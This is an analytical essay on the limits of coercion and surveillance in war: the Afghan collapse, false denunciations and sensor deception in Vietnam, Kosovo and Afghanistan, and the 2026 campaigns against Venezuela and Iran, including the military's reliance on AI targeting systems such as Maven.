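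The withdrawal best explains why the collapse came in 2021, since the other weaknesses had existed for years. But President Mohammad Najibullah's Soviet-backed government survived for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield credits Najibullah's leadership, though the Soviet Union also kept sending weapons and fuel for most of that time. Washington promised to keep funding Ghani's government, but it withdrew the contractors who maintained the government's equipment, and much of it soon stopped working.

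Corruption helps explain why so many soldiers were hungry, unpaid or missing, but fighting it could weaken the government's control. In 2015 the police commander of Uruzgan province, a notorious former warlord, was killed. Tribal elders asked Ghani to appoint the commander's brother, and Ghani refused. Over the following months, nearly 200 security posts fell to the Taliban as police changed sides. In mid-2020 the government replaced about 100 of the country's 364 district police chiefs, many with young soldiers who had no local ties. The old chiefs included criminals, but unlike their replacements, they could call on relatives and allies to defend a district.

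Both decisions were possible because Afghanistan's constitution gave the president great power over appointments. Ghani also centralized purchasing after a $200 million fuel scandal. For 2018 and 2019, the Defense Ministry planned 108 supply contracts but awarded only 49. Officials in Kabul once decided that troops in Helmand should burn coal instead of local wood, and helicopters had to carry the coal to the checkpoints. Centralization also left everyone dependent on Ghani. An Afghan squadron commander said he reached Kabul on August 14 with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. When the pilots heard that Ghani had left, those who were able to escape fled abroad in their aircraft.

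The Taliban's appeal gave them an advantage over a weak rival more than it reflected mass support. Their fighters were volunteers who often served beside brothers and cousins, and they could say they were fighting foreign occupiers and a corrupt government. Turnout in the Republic's last presidential election was only about 10 percent. The north was among the first regions to collapse, even though resistance to the Taliban had been strongest there in the 1990s. It fell because its strongmen had grown weak, not because people there had come to like the Taliban. Ghani had spent years undermining these strongmen, and many had lost touch with their followers after two decades of comfortable living.

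SIGAR does not mention Pakistan in any of its fourteen causes, perhaps because its task was to explain why forces that Washington had paid for failed. The Taliban had sanctuary in Pakistan throughout the war, so sanctuary cannot explain why soldiers surrendered in August 2021, but it does help explain why the Taliban were still strong enough to accept those surrenders after years of raids. The Ukrainian insurgents of the 1940s had no comparable refuge once Soviet allies closed the borders. The Afghanistan War Commission (2026), which Congress set up to study the whole war, has had to postpone interviews with Pakistani officials, partly because of the war with Iran.

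### Would a small American force have been enough?

General Austin Miller, the last American commander in Afghanistan, and General Kenneth McKenzie, who oversaw American forces across the region, both recommended keeping a few thousand troops in the country. A study group appointed by Congress considered such a force an inexpensive safeguard. The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) likewise attributes the defeat more to American decisions than to inevitability.

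A small American force could plausibly have prevented the collapse that summer. Contractors could have stayed under its protection and kept the helicopters flying. More important, commanders would have had reason to expect help, so fewer of them would have surrendered and led others to do the same. The rescues of Kunduz and Ghazni show that limited American help could save a city.

The low American losses of 2020 are weaker evidence for this plan than they seem. A 2024 report by House Republicans argued that the remaining troops would not have been in renewed danger, citing General Mark Milley's advice that Afghans were doing the fighting while Americans stayed mostly in secure bases (*US military warnings of dire situation in Afghanistan during withdrawal ignored*, 2024). But the Taliban had stopped attacking Americans in return for a promise to leave, and in March 2021 they threatened to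 start again if the troops stayed past May 1. If they had, holding them off might have required air strikes at about the 2019 rate, and probably more soldiers to protect the bases.

Government forces were already losing ground in 2020, when the United States still had thousands of troops in the country but was carrying out far fewer airstrikes. The Taliban closed in on several cities that autumn, and in December government forces abandoned 200 checkpoints in Kandahar province. A few thousand American troops backed by heavier bombing could probably have kept the Taliban out of the main cities but not restored the government's authority in the countryside.

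Such a force would also have had to stay for a long time. The United States was already spending more than $3 billion a year on the Afghan forces, and the Afghan air force was at least nine years from supporting itself. As long as Ghani expected the Americans to rescue him, he had little reason to share power with his rivals or prepare to fight alone. Supporters of the plan can argue that a costly stalemate was better than Taliban rule, and many Afghans would have agreed. That argument supports paying for control indefinitely, but it does not show that the yearly cost was about to fall. As of August 2026, the Afghanistan War Commission was still waiting for the memos in which Miller and McKenzie gave their advice. Its final report is now due in August 2027.

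## How watched populations feed false information to the watcher

The Afghan army's payroll system had good fingerprint records but unreliable attendance records, because officers could profit by reporting absent men as present. Any power that watches people faces some version of this problem, because people who know they are being watched can hide, pretend or accuse somebody else. Foreign armies are especially easy to mislead because they need local people to explain what they see.

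### Denunciation

Insurgents look like everybody else, and the neighbors who could point them out often keep quiet, so the army struggles to identify them. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with the enemy.

Public behavior is a poor guide to what people want. A farmer in the South Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa might attend a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next day. The Viet Cong there boasted that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported them, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all for anti-Communists.

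An army that wants to punish only its enemies relies on denunciations, in which one civilian names another. Kalyvas sees the resulting violence as a joint product of the army and the informer. The army uses force to deter people from helping the other side, while the informer who supplies the name may want revenge, a neighbor's land or the removal of a rival. In *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, he argues that violence in civil wars often has more to do with local and private conflicts than with the issue that divides the two sides.

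Because people inform mainly where they feel safe, Kalyvas expects the most selective violence in areas where one side is dominant but still has opponents. Where control is evenly contested, informing is too dangerous, and where one side has complete control, few of its enemies are left to denounce. An army that is always present can also check one neighbor's story against another's, which a patrol that visits once a month can't do.

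### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Sensors can detect movement without an informer's help. In 1966 McNamara asked a group of scientists known as the Jasons to study a barrier against infiltration from North Vietnam, and they proposed mines and battery-powered sensors. The part in Laos became Igloo White. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the United States planted some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, most of which picked up sound or ground vibrations. Aircraft relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where computers located the convoys so that analysts could work out where they were heading. Bombers could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

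Wind, thunder and frogs set off false alarms in the sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The North Vietnamese caused others by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical detectors. In *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, Nalty (2005) says they may also have played recordings of truck noise. *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*, a website about the campaign, includes stories of trucks circling a sensor to imitate a convoy, but describes them as unverified. The North Vietnamese certainly tried to deceive the system, but nobody has established how often they succeeded.

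The best-known dispute is over how many trucks the bombers hit. The Seventh Air Force reported 6,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff wrote that the last total exceeded the number of trucks thought to be in all of North Vietnam, and that most American officials cut such figures by about 30 percent, which would leave 14,000 for 1970–71. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut them by 75 percent, which would leave 5,000.

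The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the claims, noting that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had destroyed. But Nalty points out that Hanoi was also preparing for its March 1972 invasion of the South. Most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion, so Hanoi probably ordered them to cover expected losses rather than past ones.

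Poor damage assessment probably inflated the counts of destroyed trucks more than North Vietnamese tricks did. At night, crews often saw their bombs flash but saw no wrecked trucks. One program used sensor signals to bomb convoys at night. General Alton Slay of the Seventh Air Force doubted anyone could prove it had killed "a single truck."

The sensors were also a poor guide to Hanoi's intentions. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had detected unusual traffic before the 1972 invasion, but conceded that the traffic had not revealed North Vietnam's switch from infiltration to a full-scale attack.

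### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO pilots had better sensors over Kosovo in 1999, but many stayed high to avoid Serbian guns and missiles. One pilot, who flew above 10,000 feet, recalled in a 2019 NDU Press article that Serbian troops drove civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking, and that decoys multiplied as the war went on.

After the war, General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave figures for how much Serbian equipment NATO had destroyed. In May 2000, Newsweek published far lower figures from what it called a suppressed Air Force report. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* presents both sets of figures.

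| Equipment | Shelton's figure | Figure in Newsweek |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 14 |
| Armored personnel carriers | About 220 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | Up to 450 | 20 |

The same document listed 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed (Dejevsky, 2000, *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*).

The Air Force had a reasonable answer. Newsweek's source was an August 1999 working draft, according to *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine's *True Blue* explains that the draft covered only equipment still in Kosovo. The Serbian army had weeks to remove damaged vehicles before the investigators came in July.

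NATO's fuller review, described by The Independent, examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators confirmed 26 from wrecks on the ground and another 67 from several other sources. Nineteen were duplicate reports, nine had hit decoys, and investigators could not confirm the other 60. NATO could therefore support 93 strikes, about half the pilots' claims, or 14 percent counting only the wrecks. A critic disputed the total of 93, writing to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team had first made a case for only 77, then reclassified 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

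Only 5 percent of the reported strikes are known to have hit decoys, although some of the 60 unconfirmed ones may have too. Serbian figures were no more reliable. According to The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, General Nebojša Pavković, whose army fought in Kosovo, admitted losing seven tanks. The Air Force draft alone listed twice as many. NATO still got its way, partly because bridges and power stations are harder to hide than tanks.

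### Accusing a rival of being Taliban

A false accusation can do more harm than a decoy, because it can get an innocent person killed rather than just waste a bomb. False accusations were easy to make in Afghanistan in early 2002. Senior Taliban were surrendering or changing sides, and according to The Nation's *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater*, the movement had ceased to exist within a month of its military collapse. But American troops were still looking for Taliban, and Afghan commanders could win money, weapons and influence by helping to find them.

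In January 2002 American special forces raided two compounds in Khas Uruzgan, a district in central Afghanistan, killing at least 16 people and capturing 27. They released the prisoners about two weeks later, and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld acknowledged that the dead had not been Taliban or al-Qaeda. Afghan officials suspected that a local rival had misled the Americans.

Accusations become less reliable as real enemies become scarcer. Suppose people with private grudges make 10 false accusations a month, and honest informers report one in five of the insurgents in the area. If there are 200 insurgents, 40 of the 50 accusations are true. If only 10 are left, two accusations are true and 10 are false, so five out of six raids target the wrong person. The informers are as honest as before, and an army that remembers how good its tips used to be may not notice the change.

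The problem lasted long after 2002. Abdul Raziq, a militia leader who became police chief of Kandahar province, was one of Washington's most valued allies against the Taliban until his assassination in 2018. The New York Times' *America's Monster* reports that many Afghans say he used American power against his tribe's old rivals. Reporters searched more than 50,000 handwritten complaints to the provincial governor from 2011 to 2021 and found almost 2,200 suspected disappearances. These cases are unproven, and the period includes almost three years after Raziq's death.

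Many former American officials told the newspaper that they had never understood the tribal feud. Henry Ensher, the senior American civilian in Kandahar in 2010 and 2011, said instead that officials had known what they were doing but "didn't think we had a choice." Better information would not have changed the decision to support Raziq, because American officials wanted his help against the Taliban badly enough to overlook what he did with their support.

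The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anatomy of a US airstrike* (2017) examined whether strongmen in Uruzgan were influencing which targets American aircraft bombed. These men held senior security posts, some policemen fought out of uniform, and some checkpoints had reportedly changed hands. Without information from a local ally, it would have been hard to tell the two sides apart from the air.

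### When tips are accurate

Civilians also gave American forces a great deal of accurate information. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built a model of insurgency around their decision to do so. Rebels choose a level of violence, *v*, and the government chooses a level of public services, *g*. The community then decides whether to inform. If *n* measures how much it would otherwise prefer rebel rule, it informs when

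*v* + *g* > *n*.

If *n* is 5 and *g* is 2, the rebels can raise violence to 3 before people start to inform on them. If better services raise *g* to 4, the limit falls to 1.

Berman and colleagues tested the model using data on violence in 104 Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2008 and on $2.9 billion of American spending, mostly on small local projects. Reconstruction money tended to go to violent districts, so a simple comparison would make it look harmful. After adjusting for this, they found that the spending reduced violence, especially when projects were small and after the surge began in 2007. An early draft, quoted in Blattman's *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, estimated 1.9 fewer incidents per 100,000 people for each dollar spent per head. The study measured violence rather than tips, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

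Mobile phones made informing safer, because people could call from home instead of meeting a soldier. They also helped insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015) tested which effect was larger by combining the locations and start dates of 2,416 Iraqi phone towers with records of 168,730 attacks between 2004 and 2009. In the strictest comparison of districts, a typical increase of 1.8 towers led to 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, a drop of about 10 percent that faded after two months, though the estimate is only weakly statistically significant.

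Their second test is more convincing. They compared attacks in the 120 days before and after each of 1,859 towers began operating. Attacks fell by about 40 percent of their average level where a tower brought substantial new coverage, but did not clearly fall where it mainly added capacity to an existing network. If companies had just built towers in places that were about to become peaceful, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

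Shapiro and Weidmann think tips explain most of the decline. Attacks declined near the new towers, whereas intercepted calls would have helped troops find commanders over a wide area. The decline was also largest in Sunni districts, where informing had been most dangerous. They had to infer this because data on tips and interceptions were secret. A study of Africa found that new coverage instead raised the yearly chance of a recorded conflict by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Many African governments were less able to act on tips, and phones may also have made violence more likely to reach the news.

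Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents attacked phone networks in Afghanistan and India, but in Iraq they threatened companies that did not maintain them.

Later studies counted tips directly. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used weekly records from 13 Iraqi provinces. Tips fell by about 0.8 in the week after each civilian casualty caused by Coalition forces and rose by about 0.5 after each one caused by insurgents. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025), in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, examined 97,006 intelligence reports from Afghanistan. A typical rise in insurgent attacks that hurt civilians brought 12 percent more tips, and a typical rise in tips about bombs led troops to find and clear about 11 percent more bombs.

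These results are compatible with the false accusations in Kandahar. Three-quarters of the calls to Iraq's national hotline were harassment or death threats, but the hotline was useful because operators could recognize abusive calls. Soldiers can also check a report of a buried bomb by looking for it. They have no similar way to check a report that a man is secretly Taliban, which is the kind of tip a rival has most reason to invent.

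### More sensors and faster action

More sensors help when their errors are independent. A frog might set off one detector on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, but a convoy would set off a string of them in order. If each of three sensors has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, all three will give one at once only 0.1 percent of the time. But if there is a 5 percent chance that someone is fooling them all, the risk of a shared false alarm stays above 5 percent however many similar sensors the army adds. A different kind of sensor may expose the trick, just as a close look can reveal that a tank is made of wood.

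Sensors are less useful for discovering motives. A drone can confirm that an accused man owns a rifle and meets other armed men, but in rural Afghanistan many people who were not Taliban did both. The Americans could not have learned from more cameras why a commander wanted that man arrested. Sensors also cannot reliably reveal the plans of an enemy who knows what the watchers expect to see, as Hamas did before October 7, 2023. And when officials have reasons to inflate results, as some did with pacification reports in Vietnam, extra data may only give them more numbers to choose from.

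Acting faster helps with tips that are easy to check and soon go out of date, such as the location of a bomb, but with accusations against people it can increase errors over time. Suppose an army receives 80 true accusations and 20 false ones a month, and each wrongful raid reduces the true accusations it receives in every later month by one. If it takes time to check the accusations and catches 15 of the false ones, it makes five wrongful raids a month. After three months it receives 65 true accusations a month, and 24 percent of the total are false. If it acts on every accusation at once, it makes 20 wrongful raids a month. After three months it receives only 20 true accusations a month, and half of the total are false.

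The army may not notice that it is getting false information. Soldiers who dig for a reported bomb soon learn whether the tip was true. But if soldiers on a raid kill a man whom a rival has falsely accused, they may record him as a dead insurgent, which will make the rival's next accusation seem more credible.

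## Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In early 2026, American-led attacks removed the leaders of two hostile governments, Venezuela's and Iran's, but both governments stayed in power. On January 3, American special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an air strike killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Air defenses did little to stop either attack. Venezuela's government soon accepted American control over its oil revenue, while Iran's closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for about a fifth of the world's oil, and was still attacking ships and American forces nine months later.

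### What Venezuela gave up

President Trump said after the raid that the United States would "run" Venezuela, but he sent no army to do it. Occupying a country of roughly 28 million people would have taken 560,000 security personnel, by the rule of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. His administration instead dealt with Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president. Trump warned that she would face severe consequences if she did not do what he considered right. He passed over the opposition leader María Corina Machado, although her movement had published tallies showing that its candidate won the 2024 presidential election.

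Oil was the main concession. American forces had been seizing tankers since December 2025, so Venezuela could export little oil without Washington's consent. Rodríguez's government agreed to let the United States supervise oil sales and control the proceeds. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in January that Caracas would submit a monthly budget showing what it needed the money for. Venezuela also changed its oil law to give private companies more control over production, and passed an amnesty that freed some political prisoners. Washington can easily stop and restart the flow of oil money, like the supplies Truman withheld from de Gaulle's army in 1945.

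Venezuela's ruling movement has kept the presidency, the ministries and the security forces. In January, Washington left even the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, in office, though it had offered $25 million for information leading to his arrest. Nederr's *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU* described a government that was yielding to the American agenda by June but keeping its own conditions for the transition. By then, Rubio was saying that Venezuela needed a new electoral authority.

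On October 29, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" authority. She said that only someone with deep knowledge of the Venezuelan state could lead the process (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026), and she ruled out holding the vote soon (Semana, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026). She also promised guarantees for protests and a review of court cases, but gave no timetable (Montero, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*). The presidential election still had no date in early December (Lopez, *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*, 2026).

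Under American pressure, Venezuela's government gave up control of its oil revenue within weeks but has put off an election for eleven months. The compliance condition may explain the difference. Handing over the oil money leaves Rodríguez and her colleagues in power, and may even help them, because exports can resume. In an election, they could lose their offices and their protection from prosecution, so *D*, the value of what they would be giving up, is much larger. But Washington may also have pressed less hard for a vote, since it already had a cooperative government. An outsider cannot easily tell whether Rodríguez is resisting pressure to hold an election or facing little of it.

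### Maven and the target list

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that the United States put unprecedented faith in automated systems when it attacked Iran. The most important was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program to use AI in targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) writes that Google worked on the program until 2018, when it withdrew after protests, and that the software company Palantir took its place.

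Project Maven trained computer-vision algorithms on large amounts of drone video to pick out objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System shows their results on one screen with radar, satellite images and written reports, and recommends targets for people to review. In the Iran war, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the system drew on hundreds of intelligence sources, and Anthropic's language model Claude provided an additional "reasoning layer."

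American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* puts the first-day total in the 1991 air war against Iraq at just over 150. The total in Iran passed 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 325 a day after the first. (O'Connor gives the same total at one month.) Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

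These figures make it hard to argue that the campaign was too slow or too small to be a fair test of what striking many targets quickly can achieve. They do not isolate Maven's contribution, because the United States also had far more guided weapons than in 1991 and could plan the first day in advance.

By July the target list "had been mostly exhausted," Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Iran still had plenty of weapons, because a target list includes only what planners have found and consider worth bombing. Iran threatened shipping with mines, small boats and shore-launched missiles, which are cheap, easy to scatter and fairly quick to replace.

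Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. The number of targets struck, like the number of raids in Iraq, does not show whether the enemy is closer to giving in.

### The Minab school and the record in Somalia

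On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations, which attributed the mistake to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation, so Maven's exact role is unclear.

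If an old record put the school on the list, a faster system would have passed the error along unless somebody checked the record. Checking gets harder as lists get longer. Suppose 1 percent of proposed targets contain a serious error. If reviewers catch nine out of ten errors on a list of 1,000, one gets through. If the list grows to 10,000 and the same reviewers, now rushed, catch only half the errors, 50 get through. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks checking the results afterward matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

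Maven's earlier record is hard to judge because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, to examine Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
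|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in that rate accounts for only the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in four if the true share had not changed.

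The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived. American forces in parts of Somalia no longer needed near certainty that they would not harm civilians, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The data support this conclusion, but they don't rule out that harm would have risen more without Maven.

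During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven's correct detection of a vehicle contributed to an attack on people who posed no threat.

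### Succession in Iran

Killing Khamenei did not bring down the Islamic Republic. His son Mojtaba succeeded him and, according to Just Security, is at least as hard-line. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel army, kept their authority and may have gained more. U.S. Air Force doctrine holds that attacks on leaders work best against a single charismatic ruler who is hard to replace. Institutions that share authority tend to produce a successor, much as the Taliban kept replacing commanders lost in raids.

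Both Venezuela and Iran had successors, so having one cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The leaders who survived the two attacks probably expected different futures for themselves. In Caracas, American forces took one man and left his colleagues in office. In Iran, the attackers killed the head of state on the opening night, and Trump told the security forces to lay down their arms or "face certain death," as the Stimson Center reports. Iranian officers could reasonably have wondered what would happen to them after they disarmed.

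Just Security argues that killing Khamenei also used up the campaign's greatest leverage before any bargaining had begun, and signaled that the regime's survival was at stake, which helps explain why Iran was willing to endure so much damage. The argument fits Schelling's point about keeping the power to hurt in reserve, but it is an inference about what Iran's leaders thought, and they might have fought just as hard if Khamenei had lived.

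However, Iran still had someone able to make peace after the strike. When its president signed an agreement with Trump in June, Mojtaba Khamenei announced that he had permitted it despite having a "different view" of what it should contain. A hard-line successor could therefore approve a deal, and he had enough authority for the government to want his approval.

### Shifting aims and failed truces

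American officials gave different accounts of what the war was for. Phenomenal World's *The Venezuela Illusion* (2026) notes that Trump promised to topple the Islamic Republic, while Rubio called the attack pre-emptive. Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the core aims were to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile programs and weaken its navy. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open when the war began, later became another aim.

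In March the United States sent Iran a 15-point plan. According to media reports summarized by the Arms Control Association, the plan called for Iran to dismantle its uranium enrichment program and never enrich again, suspend ballistic missile activities, and reopen the strait. Iran rejected it. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on April 8, the first of several pauses that did not last.

| Date | Step toward a settlement | What followed |
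|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Ceasefire | Strait stays closed; attacks restart in May |
| June 14–17 | Memorandum to end the war | New attacks two weeks later; Trump declares the ceasefire over in July |
| Late July | Both sides pause attacks | Trump announces more strikes on August 2 |
| Late September | Talks in New York on a phased deal | Trump rejects a ceasefire proposal |
| Early November | Indirect talks; Washington reports progress | Iran still attacking US forces and tankers in late November |

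After the April ceasefire, Tehran said it would not reopen the strait until Washington ended its blockade of Iran (Gambrell, *Here's what to know about ceasefire negotiations between the U.S. and Iran*, 2026). In May, Iran also refused to send its highly enriched uranium abroad (Michigan Public, *Prospects fade for imminent end to Iran war as attacks restart*, 2026).

The June memorandum required much less of Iran than the March plan had. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed that, at a minimum, it would dilute its enriched uranium at home under international supervision. The two sides left enrichment itself for a final deal, to be negotiated within 60 days. Washington promised to lift all its sanctions and to let Iran sell oil in the meantime. The strait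 would reopen at once, and Iran and Oman would work out how to run it in the future. Members of both American parties criticized the memorandum as a win for Iran.

It also did little to convince Iran that the attacks were over. Trump threatened to resume them if no final deal followed. The text covered both sides' allies and included Lebanon, but the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it did not bind Israel, whose troops stayed in southern Lebanon. In Pauly's terms, Washington was a coercer that could not control its allies. Washington also had grounds to distrust Iran. It accused Iran of launching drones at two ships in the strait at the end of June, and retaliated.

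By then the Strait of Hormuz had become the main issue. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran wanted international recognition of its control there and planned to charge ships tolls from mid-August. On July 11, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported that the renewed fighting had pushed up oil prices, a sensitive matter for Trump before the November elections. *Mediators see progress in efforts to halt Iran war* (Magdy and Becatoros, 2026) described a new pause later that month, but it was short. In August, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026), the Trump administration appeared ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping Tehran would eventually give way on its nuclear program.

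Air power had trouble reopening the Strait of Hormuz because Iran only had to make shipowners afraid to use it, which didn't require stopping every ship. Suppose a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million and a voyage earns $5 million. The owner will sail only if the chance of losing the ship is below 2.5 percent. If air strikes cut that chance from 20 percent to 4 percent, the tanker still stays in port, and Iran can keep the risk at that level with an occasional drone attack.

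This gave Iran a way to coerce the United States. In mid-September, Iran dismissed talks and tied reopening the strait to its demands, while Trump said Tehran wanted an agreement "quickly and badly" (The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026)). Nine days later, The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) described negotiations to reopen the strait in exchange for an end to the American blockade. But by the end of the month, Trump had rejected a ceasefire proposal, though Tehran was still expecting an answer to it, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

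Indirect talks were under way again on November 3, according to AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*. Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections that day, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their losses. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the passage. The war still had no lasting settlement at the start of December.

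### The case that the campaign worked

According to The Washington Institute, Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. This claim is reasonable if the objectives were those Hegseth gave in March. The United States could sink ships and destroy missile factories without Iran's consent, and even Just Security, which describes the campaign as a strategic disappointment so far, reports that it substantially degraded Iran's forces. By this standard, the failure of the truces is a diplomatic problem and is weak evidence of how well the military did.

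The claim is weaker for the nuclear program. Trump said that the American strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, yet he went to war again eight months later. In August nobody outside Iran could verify where much of its enriched uranium was. Aircraft cannot count a stockpile they have buried, so confirming that the program is gone requires inspectors, and Iran has to let them in. Iran's continuing attacks also show that it can still threaten its neighbors, although with fewer weapons than before.

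Another defense is that the United States stopped too early. On this view, a government that survives 38 days of bombing and then gets a ceasefire learns that it can outlast the next round too. Just Security partly supports this argument. It criticizes the pattern of strikes and pauses because each pause gave Iran time to adapt, and it says nobody had prepared a follow-up operation to exploit the shock of the first days.

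The bombing resumed, but Iran still did not comply. By July most of the known targets were gone, so supporters of a longer campaign would have to explain what more bombing would have hit. By August American stocks of munitions and interceptors were also running down. Supporters can fairly point out that the later strikes came in bursts, so nobody tested what several more months of steady bombing would have done.

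Going further might also have meant an invasion, which, according to Just Security, would have been needed to topple the regime. By the 20-per-1,000 rule, controlling a country of about 90 million would take 1.8 million security personnel, however cheap and fast targeting becomes. That is roughly four times the strength of the active US Army.

### Why one government complied

The two campaigns differed in nearly every way that the compliance condition treats as important.

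| | Venezuela | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the demand | Control of oil revenue, with an election left for later | At first, an end to enrichment and missile activity, with talk of toppling the regime |
| Assurance for surviving leaders | Most kept their posts | Threats of death, and new attacks after each truce |
| Ability to hurt back | Very little | Could close the strait and strike US bases and Gulf states |
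| Fear of further demands | An election, at some point | Aims that kept changing, and two wars in nine months |

The condition given earlier has no term for hurting back. Let *R* be the value of the better terms that a target expects to win by doing so. Refusing then costs *pH* − *R*, and the target yields when

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *D* + *F* + *R*.

A target with *H* = 100, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1, *D* = 40, *F* = 15 and *R* = 0 yields, because the left side is 80 and the right side is 55. If *q* alone rises to 0.4, because the survivors no longer believe that complying will save them, the left side falls to 50 and the target refuses. With the other numbers unchanged, it also refuses if a larger demand raises *D* to 70, if fear of later demands raises *F* to 45, or if a nearby strait makes *R* worth 30. Iran differed in all four ways, and any one of them could have been enough to make it refuse.

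Several writers instead attribute the outcomes to the kind of regime. Aba-namay (2026), in *Why Iran Metabolizes the Pressure that Broke Venezuela*, argues that outside pressure widens existing splits in a weakly organized government but unites a well-organized one. American sanctions helped cut Venezuela's oil production from about 2 million barrels a day in 2016 to below 700,000 in 2020, leaving its factions less money to share. In Iran, sanctions pushed trade into smuggling networks that the Revolutionary Guards and religious foundations control. Powerful Iranians therefore came to depend more on the regime, even as the currency collapsed and large protests broke out. Carnegie Council's *Iran Is Not Venezuela—But That's Not the Point* (2026) similarly calls Iran an "endurance regime" built over decades of war and isolation.

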